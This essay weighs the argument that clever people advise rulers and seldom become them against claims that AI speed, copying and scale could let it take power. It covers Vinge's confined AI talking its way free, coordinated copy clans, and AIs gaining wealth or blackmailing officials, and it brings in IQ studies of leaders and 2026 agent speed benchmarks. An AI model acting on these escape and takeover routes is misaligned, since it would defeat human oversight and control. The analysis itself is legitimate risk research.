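# Speed, copying and scale as sources of AI power that clever people lack

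## The argument from clever people who do not rule, and the reply to it

People who fear that advanced AI could take control away from humans usually argue that a machine better than any person at planning, inventing and persuading could get its way even against people who tried to stop it. A common objection is the adviser analogy, which holds that highly intelligent people usually advise rulers and do not become them, so a highly intelligent AI would not gain power either. The cleverest people seldom run countries or companies, and many of them work for someone less clever. The analogy's best-known advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

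The usual reply is that an AI could have advantages that no clever person has. It could think much faster, run as thousands or millions of copies at once, pass a skill to all of them by copying a file, and need fewer people to help it. Parts of this reply are decades older than LeCun's argument. Whether it works depends on how large these advantages are, what limits them, and whether they are the kind that bring power.

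### LeCun's argument, 2019 to 2023

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people overrate the danger of an AI takeover because "we tend to conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". They argued that natural selection gave animals goals such as survival, and that intelligence evolved as one tool for reaching them, as horns and claws did. On this view, AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

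LeCun and Zador supported this with examples of other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males live more loosely and often fight, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador took these cases to suggest that dominance-seeking is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. They also wrote that "those who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest among us", but offered no data for this claim.

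In 2023 LeCun made the comparison with humans central to his argument, in a social media post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He granted that AI will at some point surpass humans in every domain that humans can handle, but denied that humans would then stop being the "apex species", by which he meant the species that sets the agenda. Even among humans, he wrote, the smartest do not dominate the rest, and "more importantly" they are not the ones who want to. He attributed the drive to dominate to evolution in a social species with hierarchies, and said that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have something like it. He added that politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, yet the leader makes the decisions and most of the staff do not want the leader's job. LeCun concluded that people will build AI on the same pattern, as a "supersmart-but-non-dominating"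 member of staff.

That October, LeCun gave the Financial Times a shorter version of the argument, quoted in Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). He argued that if the cleverest people had wanted to rule over others, scientists such as Einstein would have gained wealth and power, but they gained neither. Gizmodo objected that Einstein was a worldwide celebrity in his lifetime, which is true, but fame is not the same as power over others. LeCun has not changed his mind. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in October 2026 he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he blamed that year's incidents with runaway AI agents on badly designed test environments.

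### Desire and ability

These statements conflate the claim that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate (the desire claim) with the claim that it does not give the power to dominate, even to someone who wants to (the ability claim).

LeCun puts most of his weight on desire. The standard objection there is that a system can seek power without any drive to dominate. Money, access and freedom from interference help with almost any ambitious goal, so a system that plans well may pursue them as means. Speed, copying and scale have little bearing on that dispute, since a system with no use for power does not acquire one by running faster or in more copies. They bear on the ability claim, which in full runs like this:

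1. The most intelligent people seldom hold the most power, and many of them serve people less intelligent than themselves.
2. So a large advantage in intelligence does not by itself enable anyone to take power.
3. A highly intelligent AI would stand to humans as a brilliant adviser stands to a ruler: ahead in intelligence, with no other advantage that matters for power.
4. So a highly intelligent AI would not be able to take power from humans.

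The reply from speed and copying denies step 3. But the desire claim creates a separate problem for the move from step 1 to step 2. If clever people rarely want power, the fact that they rarely have it is weak evidence about whether they could get it. Similarly, a basketball coach would learn little about the value of height from a town where tall people never try out for the team.

In his remark about Einstein, LeCun reasoned that if the smartest people had wanted to dominate, they would have become rich and powerful, and since they did not, they did not want to. That inference holds only if very clever people who want power tend to get it, which the ability claim denies. Einstein could be evidence for either claim, but hardly for both. The Scientific American article has the same tension. LeCun and Zador described intelligence as the means to a goal, and wrote that among our primate ancestors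 "intelligence was key to social dominance". That is close to conceding that intelligence confers ability, at least in the setting where it evolved.

So LeCun's own position probably depends on the claim about desire, and on his confidence that engineers can build the docile staff member he describes. The claim about ability is still worth considering separately, because other people hold it, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whose slogan is "intelligence isn't power". It would also be the more reassuring of the two if it were true, since an AI unable to take power would be safe in this respect even if its designers got its goals wrong.

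### Weights, copies and agents

Step 3 pictures the AI as one adviser in one office. Engineers do not run AI that way.

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. In training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model handles text well, which takes a great deal of time and money for a leading model. Inference is running the finished model to do work. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens. It normally writes tokens in order, each one depending on those before it. Serial speed is how fast a single session gets through steps that must follow one another.

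Each running session is a copy, or instance. Thousands of copies can use the same weights at once, each with its own text. Every copy has the skills that training put into the weights and needs no further training to use them. What a copy learns during its session stays there unless a person or program passes it on, either as text for other copies to read or as material for further training.

A model becomes an agent when software lets it take a series of actions toward a goal. The model writes a command, and the software carries it out, for example by searching the web or running a program, and returns the result as text. The model then writes the next command, and so on until it reaches the goal or gives up.

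Human advisers do not come in this form. A finance minister with one excellent economist cannot have five thousand of her by Monday.

### The reply before LeCun: Good, Solomonoff and Vinge

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good, is the classic early statement of machine superiority. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Speed plays only a small part in his argument. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he credited the machine with speed and accuracy in routine calculation but said people had the advantage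 in imagination.

Good's argument is therefore mostly about being cleverer, and a believer in the adviser analogy could accept nearly all of it while still seeing the machine as a brilliant inventor on somebody's staff. Good saw this gap himself, and wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, introduced the argument from copying. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) pointed out that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a lot, but training the next would cost very little because the first machine's memory could be transferred to it. He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were behind the progress of computer science. He thought that about ten years after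 the first machine with human-level ability in such fields, there could be ten thousand duplicates of it, with a combined capacity close to that of the whole profession.

He then worked out what might follow. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the yearly spending on machines, in units where *R* = 1 would buy a second community in one year at the starting price. Solomonoff assumed that

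- dc/dt = R·x (the community grows with spending and with what a dollar buys), and
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c (a larger community improves computers proportionally faster).

He set A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.17 so that, with *c* held at 1, the computing power a dollar buys would double every four years, which was the trend he saw at the time. Together the two equations give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because the growth of *c* depends on its square, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time, about 11 years for *R* = 0.1 and under five years for *R* = 1.

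Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He noted that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, and he settled for a hundredfold increase over the 11 years. The doubtful assumption is the second equation, in which doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however hard the remaining problems get. In an afterthought, however, he suggested that extra capacity inside one machine would help more than its size implies, because all the machine's parts could access each other's contents in full detail, while two scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing.

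Solomonoff's machines do science and forecast the effects of policy, while people still make the decisions, perhaps badly. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, then connected speed to power in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering the proposal to confine a superhuman machine physically and use only its results. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their houses, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

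Vinge's prisoner is an adviser, which makes this the earliest of these texts to bear directly on LeCun's comparison. A year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute outside. But the masters still read and act at their own pace, a limit Vinge did not pursue. If one of them spends ten minutes on a memo, the prisoner waits 19 years for the answer. The prisoner therefore has very long to prepare for each exchange but does not get many more exchanges, and persuading people tends to take several.

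Vinge also doubted that speed would be the most important difference. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought strongly superhuman minds would differ from ours in kind. He expected them to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and expected that parts of them could be copied and merged.

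### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted these strands into three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

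The forms suit different work. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. Collective intelligence needs work that divides into parts, and communication between those parts adds work. Bostrom thought each form could eventually be used to develop the other two, so in the long run all three could do the same tasks.

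The reply to the adviser analogy relies on speed, copying and scale, so it needs only the speed and collective forms of superintelligence. A defender of the reply can grant that each copy is no cleverer than LeCun's brilliant staff member and still hold that the whole system differs from any staff member who ever lived. This makes the reply more modest than Good's argument and easier to check against existing systems. But if the copies lack some ability that gaining power requires, as Vinge's dog illustrates, adding more copies or running them faster may not supply it.

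### Two lists of digital advantages, 2014 and 2026

Bostrom also listed ten advantages that he expected digital minds to have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Five concern hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, compared with 300 million for light, and their slowness limits the size of a brain. For a signal to make a round trip within a hundredth of a second, two parts of a brain can be at most 60 centimetres apart, while two parts of an optical network can be 1,500 kilometres apart. Computers can also have more parts than fit in a skull, larger memories, and better reliability and longer lives. The five software advantages are that people can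 edit a program, duplicate it, give all the duplicates one goal, let them swap memories as files, and add special modules for subjects such as engineering.

The ratio of ten million compares the speed of components, which is a poor guide to how fast a whole system thinks. A single processor cycle does not produce a thought, and a model performs an enormous number of operations to write one token. Bostrom himself noted that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of the computers of 2014.

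Twelve years later, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own list in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). It has six advantages, most of which have a counterpart in Bostrom's ten.

| What the advantage concerns | 2014 list | 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Speed of computational elements; internal communication speed | Internal processing speed; input/output speed |
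| Scale | Number of computational elements | Internal processing speed, so far as it comes from parallel computing |
| Copying | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
| Shared learning | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of learning experiences |
| Memory | Storage capacity | Working memory capacity and memorization |
| Hardware | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Substrate independence (a partial match) |
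| Redesign | Editability; new modules, modalities and algorithms | no entry |
| Common purpose | Goal coordination | no entry |

Speed, copying and shared learning appear both in Bostrom's list and in the later one by Genewein and colleagues, who can cite working systems where Bostrom had to reason from physics. They note that models already take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. A copy, they add, can carry over the original's memory state, its "lifetime experience", as well as its skills, and operators can halt, store and restart it when needed. Shared learning is also a theme of Hinton's warnings, but Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of what another agent did is sometimes not enough to learn how to make good decisions.

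The list by Genewein and colleagues also omits common purpose, which matters more for power. The list covers only properties that grow with computing power, so the omission doesn't mean they deny the importance of common purpose. Bostrom expected a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one goal, to avoid the quarrels that slow down every human organisation. Genewein and colleagues do discuss collectives with extreme internal cooperation, but as one possibility among several. Another is a mass of very different systems that organise themselves through something like a market. A million copies with different aims could still serve as a workforce, but they would need a shared aim to act as a faction.

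The same selection rule explains why the authors expect the gap between AI and people to widen. They estimate growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten billion times in ten years. They warn that every factor is uncertain and that the trend may not last. They also list possible advantages of human brains. Analog computation like the brain's could in principle use less energy, and people may form deep concepts because they can take in and give out so little information, a limit that machines don't have.

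The paper defines superintelligence as at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and it allows that a single such system may consist of millions of instances. LeCun compared the AI with a member of the leader's staff, but on this definition a large corporation or an entire research field is a closer human counterpart.

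Neither list includes the last advantage in the reply, needing less help from other people. Fast processors and easy copying do not determine who will sign the contracts, guard the buildings or obey the orders. Genewein and colleagues expect the interfaces through which AI acts on the world, and the legal limits on it, to matter greatly, but leave both outside the scope of their paper.

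## Finding out why clever people rarely rule

The adviser analogy begins with the claim that the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power. LeCun offered no data for it, but other researchers have some. The best comes from Sweden, where for decades the military gave almost every young man an intelligence test. The claim is roughly true. Leaders tend to be cleverer than average but well short of the cleverest. The implications for AI depend on why this happens, and the usual explanations would not all apply to an AI.

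### Tests of politicians, executives and managers

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the military's test results to records of the people who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden. The test scored each man from 1 to 9, with each step equal to about 7.5 IQ points. (The average IQ is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.) Among men born between 1951 and 1980, the average score was 5.1. Candidates who failed to win a council seat averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Family background explains only part of this, since the gap between elected politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

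Psychologists also interviewed conscripts and gave them a score for leadership, which reflected traits such as perseverance, willingness to take responsibility and tolerance of stress. These are the averages for men in several occupations in 2011:

| Occupation | Intelligence score | Leadership score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
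| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

People who study politics and the economy for a living are cleverer than the people who run them, which is close to LeCun's picture of a leader with smarter staff. These scholars also have some of the lowest leadership scores in the table.

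Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same military tests for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above 1.3 billion dollars) scored higher than 83% of men on intelligence and higher than 92% on the psychologist's assessment. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5% for intelligence. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive, giving the psychologist's score a weight of 58%, intelligence 31% and height 12%. By those weights, one extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points.

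Clever people would seldom rule even if intelligence helped a great deal, because hardly anyone rules. Adams and colleagues report that 17% of the large-company executives came from the top 4% of men for intelligence. Going by the ratios they give, there were only about 145 of these executives in the sample. About 25 of the jobs therefore went to the 52,000 cleverest men, or one for every 2,100 of them, and the other 120 went to the remaining 1.25 million men, or one for every 10,400. Men in the top group were about five times as likely to get the job, but almost none of them got it.

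The first step of the ability argument is therefore true but too weak to establish the second, that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't enable anyone to take power.

### Whether too much intelligence hurts

A stronger version of the human premise is that very high intelligence hinders leaders. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory of this kind that Simonton had published in 1985. According to the theory, a leader gains influence from people who can follow what the leader says, meaning those at most one standard deviation (15 IQ points) less clever, and loses it to people clever enough to show the leader up.

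Suppose a leader is *z* standard deviations above the group's average, and let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. Then

- the share of the group who are less clever than the leader but can still follow is Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1),
- the share who are cleverer than the leader is 1 − Φ(z), and
- the difference between them is largest at z = ½ + ln 2 ≈ 1.19.

The ideal leader is thus about 18 IQ points cleverer than the average member of the group. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they predicted that the ideal manager would have an IQ of 124.

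Researchers collected ratings of 379 mid-level managers, mostly at multinational companies, from 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and bosses. The ratings rose steeply with IQ, peaked at about 120, and were clearly falling once IQ reached 128. But only 171 of the managers had taken the IQ test. If their scores followed a normal curve, only about ten were above 128, so I would not put much weight on the exact shape of the curve at the high end.

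The ratings also record how a manager comes across, which is different from what the manager achieves. Antonakis and colleagues stress this difference and cite Simonton's work on US presidents. In that work, estimates of a president's intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of his performance (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), although the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins. Antonakis and colleagues also expect the best IQ for a top executive to be much higher than 120. Adams and colleagues looked at careers instead of ratings and found that pay and company size rose steadily with ability, with no downturn.

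None of this work isolates people as clever as Einstein. The top score on the Swedish test, 9, covers the best 4% of men, so an able engineer and Einstein would get the same score. The evidence that the very cleverest people rarely rule is still anecdotal.

### Five possible causes

The analogy applies to AI only if whatever keeps clever people out of power would also keep an AI out. There are at least five possible causes, and several probably operate at once.

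Clever people may not want power, as LeCun believes. In Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*, Knüpfer similarly suggested that many of the smartest people may feel the pressure and uncertainty of the top job are not worth the money. The Swedish political data offer some support for this. Where mayors earned more relative to local incomes, the candidates at the top of the party lists had higher intelligence scores, as one would expect if able people need some persuading. But a lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, because many able people do go into management. Adams and colleagues found about 18,000 male managers who had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. That is more than 100 for every large-company chief executive, and 3,610 of them were already running smaller companies.

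A lack of interest would hold back an AI too, if training produced a system with no use for power, however fast it ran.

Another possibility is that political skill is a different ability from the one that intelligence tests measure. There is fairly good Swedish evidence for this. Intelligence and leadership scores had a correlation of only 0.34, and leadership counted for almost twice as much in predicting who became a chief executive. An AI that was brilliant at physics but poor at reading people would have the same trouble as a human physicist with those traits, and making a thousand copies of it would not make it better at reading people.

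AI researchers generally use "intelligence" to mean more than what an IQ test measures. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people in virtually every domain of human activity, which would include persuading, bargaining and managing. A defender of the adviser analogy can't use the narrow sense of "intelligence" for professors and the broad sense for AI. Testing is needed to find out whether a particular system has political skill.

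Copying does help with one part of the problem. Simonton's theory assumes that a very clever leader can't just use simpler language with the group, because some listeners would find it condescending and others would find it unsophisticated. This is a difficulty for someone giving one speech to a whole room, but separate copies of a model could speak to each listener privately, at that listener's level.

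People may also be too alike for a comparison between a genius and an average person to reveal much about what a far larger gap would do. Katja Grace (2022) uses chess to dispute this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is not a narrow band at the top. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

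Grace's example shows that people can differ a lot in skill and that such differences can matter a great deal. By the standard Elo formula, a player who is 2,000 points behind should expect to win about one game in 100,000. But chess players start with equal pieces, unlike people competing for power. If clever people rarely rule because their advantage in intelligence is small, an AI far more intelligent than anyone would not be held back for that reason, but an AI that merely had many copies at human level would not get the same benefit.

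Speed, copying and scale directly change only the remaining two causes. One is that a person has one body and one working day. An adviser can attend one meeting at a time and has to leave everything else to other people, who are often less able and have plans of their own. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and that the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not bring it to a quick end. Even a scientist who did the work of ten people would have added only 0.01% to that workforce. Grace accepts that the project might have taken twice as long without a few individuals, but suspects that they were mostly the people running it. An AI that can run as many copies at once is limited in this way only by the supply of computers.

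The other is that a ruler needs supporters. Political scientists call a ruler's essential supporters the winning coalition. A clever person who wants to rule has to win over party members, officers, investors or voters, and Antonakis and colleagues' ratings suggest that being much cleverer than those people may not help. An AI would face this obstacle too, but copies of it could do some of the work rulers depend on people for, such as administration, programming and analysis. The copies could not vote, and they would need machines or willing humans for anything physical.

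### One scientist or a whole organisation

If a lack of working time and supporters is a large part of why clever people rarely rule, a lone adviser is a poor comparison for an AI with many copies. No scientist has worked in ten thousand places at once, so scientists' careers offer little evidence about what such an AI could do. This doesn't show that the AI would succeed.

A firm, an army or a state is a closer match for such an AI than a clever person is. Each can do many things at once, keep going when members leave, and put specialists on every part of a problem. Genewein and colleagues make a similar comparison, measuring superintelligence against tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. The system also has to finish perhaps ten times faster than the experts, who may use only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues set that limit because better tools keep making people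 more capable, and without it the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

Thirty thousand experts working for ten years do 300,000 years of expert work. A system that did the same work in one year would match 300,000 experts working full time. No single adviser could do nearly that much, but some companies and armies employ more than 300,000 people, though not all of them are experts.

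Comparing the AI to an organisation makes it look less strange, but this is not especially reassuring, because organisations do hold power. Armies have overthrown many governments, and the East India Company, which began as a trading business, came to rule much of India. But no company or army has taken over the world, and most obey the law most of the time.

Grace challenges the standard argument for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that do not fully match human welfare, and they can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity, so she thinks the argument proves too much. She anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, and that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. If so, she says, the argument about AI has to include those differences.

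A company that plans a serious crime has to find employees who will carry it out, and any of them may refuse, resign or call the police. An AI system made of copies may have no such employees. So the best human comparison is probably a large organisation whose staff rarely disagree with its aims, and history has few clear examples.

### Grace's doubts about how much power intelligence buys

Grace also questions whether intelligence brings much power. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly 6,000 to 18,500 dollars a year more than people of average IQ, which is an advantage but far from domination. Grace adds that elephants do not rule gnats, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. These two examples are weaker evidence than the earnings figure, because elephants have no interest in ruling gnats and Mensa is a social club. But the earnings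 figure is an average for fairly clever people, so it reveals little about extremely clever ones.

Her more important argument is about where human power comes from. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because other people built up knowledge and tools, and because banks, communications and trade let huge numbers of people cooperate. An AI only somewhat cleverer than a person would add to this shared knowledge and these tools, as clever people do, but would not by itself produce technology to rival a whole society's.

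How much power an AI drew from that stock would depend on its position in society. People gain influence by earning wages, owning property, voting and being trusted. Grace notes that an AI may have none of these, that its owners would collect the money, and that employers would have reason to avoid a worker whose aims they could not check. She thinks such disadvantages could outweigh a moderate lead in intelligence.

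*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a published reply, says this could happen if AI improves slowly, but would take strict rules enforced worldwide. Governments would have to stop AIs from holding wealth, for instance in cryptocurrency, and find out whether an AI had blackmailed or persuaded any powerful person into acting for it. Meanwhile, many people would profit from cooperating with AIs. A complete ban does seem that difficult, but Grace's argument requires only enough distrust and exclusion to offset the AI's advantages. How much is enough depends on how large those advantages are.

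According to the same reply, progress would not be limited by human brains, which reason a hundred times more slowly than AIs. The reply gives no measurement to support that figure. It also relies mostly on an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. Grace accepts that such a feedback loop could exist, but says the case for a quick disaster needs evidence that the loop is fast.

The best reply to Grace may come from her own account of human power. If people are powerful because many minds share what they learn and work together, then a single brilliant AI is not much of a threat, but a large population of connected copies could be powerful for the same reason. Grace largely concedes this. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating. She considers human extinction a reasonable concern, though not overwhelmingly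 likely.

Grace therefore thinks much depends on the total amount of thinking that AIs do. If they were together slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, but if they matched a million modern civilisations, they probably could. It also matters how much of that thinking serves the AIs' own goals, and what share of that part goes into gaining power. For illustration, if AIs did as much thinking as 100 million people, 1% of it served their own goals, and a tenth of that 1% went into gaining power, their effort to gain power would equal that of 100,000 people, about as many as worked on the Manhattan Project.

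## Measuring how much faster an AI works

How much thinking AIs do in total depends on how fast each copy works and how many copies there are. Guesses about how much faster AIs work than people vary widely. Bostrom's comparison of components gave a factor of ten million, Vinge imagined a million, and the published reply to Grace gave a hundred. Measurements from 2026 are much lower. Leading models write about 15 times faster than people talk, and where researchers have timed both on similar tasks, the AI ranged from barely faster to about six times as fast.

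### Why chip speed is a poor guide

Bostrom's figure of ten million is the ratio of a processor's two billion cycles a second to a neuron's 200 firings a second. This ratio doesn't measure how much faster an AI works, because a brain and a chip need very different numbers of these small steps to produce the same result.

A person talking at 150 words a minute produces one token every 0.3 seconds, in which time a neuron can fire at most 60 times. A model that writes 50 tokens a second spends 0.02 seconds on each, in which time its processor goes through 40 million cycles. The processor cycles ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, but it uses about 670,000 times as many steps per token, so the model produces tokens only 15 times as fast as the person.

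The brain needs so few steps because its roughly 86 billion neurons all work at once. A chip also does many calculations at once, but far too few to produce a token in a single step, so it works through the model in stages. It spends much of its time fetching the weights from memory, which a faster clock does little to speed up.

It makes more sense to compare output, either by how fast a model and a person produce text or by how long each takes to finish the same task.

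### Tokens per second

A person speaking 150 words a minute produces 200 tokens a minute, or about 3.3 a second. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second is about 15 times faster than that speaker and about 56 times faster than someone typing 40 words a minute. A 750-word memo takes five minutes to say, 19 minutes to type and 20 seconds for the copy to write.

Fifty tokens a second is close to the speed of leading models. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives a speed of 62 tokens a second for that Anthropic model, or 55 to 69 depending on how much effort the user asks for. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 45 to 49 for OpenAI's model, while a separate measurement by the firm gives 54. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78.1 for that Chinese model.

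Some models are far faster. AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at 965 tokens a second and Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, at 17,000 on custom chips.

| Model | Tokens a second | Multiple of speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–54 | 14–16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 | 17–21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 965 | 290 |
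| Llama 3.1 8B on custom chips | 17,000 | 5,100 |

So 15 is not a physical limit. But the fastest model in the table is by far the weakest, and its weights had to shrink a lot to reach that speed. Even an adviser who talked 5,000 times faster than anyone else would not be much of a threat if the advice were often wrong.

### What the 15-times figure leaves out

The comparison with speech assumes that a model and a person need the same number of tokens for the same job. Often they don't, because people do much of their thinking without words.

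*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. One set of tasks came from OSWorld, a collection of short desktop jobs such as tidying a list of film titles in a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra, on its low-effort setting, wrote an average of 1,579 tokens per task. A person would need almost eight minutes to say that much aloud, but people complete OSWorld tasks in a median time of under two minutes because they can see where a button is and click it.

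Models also write many tokens that add little. A model usually writes out private reasoning before it answers. GPT-6 Astra takes 200 seconds to begin its answer on its highest setting and three seconds on its lowest. According to Artificial Analysis, the highest setting used 5.3 times as many tokens as the lowest on a broad set of tests, took 19.2 minutes per task instead of 3.1, and scored 57 instead of 43. The top scorer on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 on its highest setting, was also among the slowest, at 41.5 minutes per task.

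Differences between models can be just as large. On the OSWorld tasks, the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched the score of GPT-6 Astra on its high setting but used 6.6 times as many tokens and took 4.4 times as long. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that writing fewer tokens contributes more to an agent's speed than writing tokens faster.

Mistakes reduce an AI's speed advantage. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and somebody can tell at once whether it worked, the average number of attempts needed is 1/*p*. A copy that is 15 times faster per attempt but succeeds half the time is 7.5 times faster overall, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time is 1.5 times faster. Failures can also take longer than successes. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents on the analysis of biological images, the runs with the worst results took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 for those with good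 results.

The formula assumes that failure is partly bad luck, which is often false. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times out of five, but never fully completed the other six. Faster retries would probably not have helped with those six.

Too little thinking can also waste time. When the same researchers raised the effort setting of an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from low to medium, the model wrote more than twice as many tokens but finished in 268 seconds instead of 492. On the low setting, it had kept repeating failed actions, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

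### Timing the same task

Elapsed time is a better measure because it includes silent thought, wasted tokens and repeated attempts. It also includes time the agent spends waiting for software.

On OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra on its low setting took an average of 89.5 seconds per task, while people took a median of 112. The agent was therefore only about 1.25 times faster, though it was also more reliable, scoring 91% against 72% for people. Excluding the computer's response time, the agent took 75.7 seconds. It wrote about 21 tokens a second during that time, less than half the speed that Artificial Analysis measured, because it also had to send requests and process screenshots.

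The lead is larger on long tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes, at its high setting, which would make it about six times faster. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task, based on the company's simulation of response times, which would make the model 2.4 times faster. Both ratios are rough because the agents' averages include tasks they failed, and Aggarwal and colleagues used only 52 of the tasks.

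*NeuDiff Agent* (2026) describes a system that helps scientists work out a crystal's structure from neutron measurements. The system cut the time from the first request to the finished structure file from 435 minutes to 86.5, a factor of five. That total includes the time the scientist spends answering the agent's questions.

| Work | People | AI, or people with AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
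| Short desktop tasks | 112 seconds | 90 seconds | 1.25 |
| Long desktop tasks, OpenAI's simulation | 96 minutes | 40 minutes | 2.4 |
| Crystal structure analysis | 435 minutes | 86.5 minutes | 5 |
| Long desktop tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues | 96 minutes | 15 minutes | 6.3 |

METR is a research group that tests AI agents, mostly on software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on tasks they complete successfully. Fast typing is part of the reason, but the main reason is that agents take fewer actions. They often write a program correctly in one go and have less to look up.

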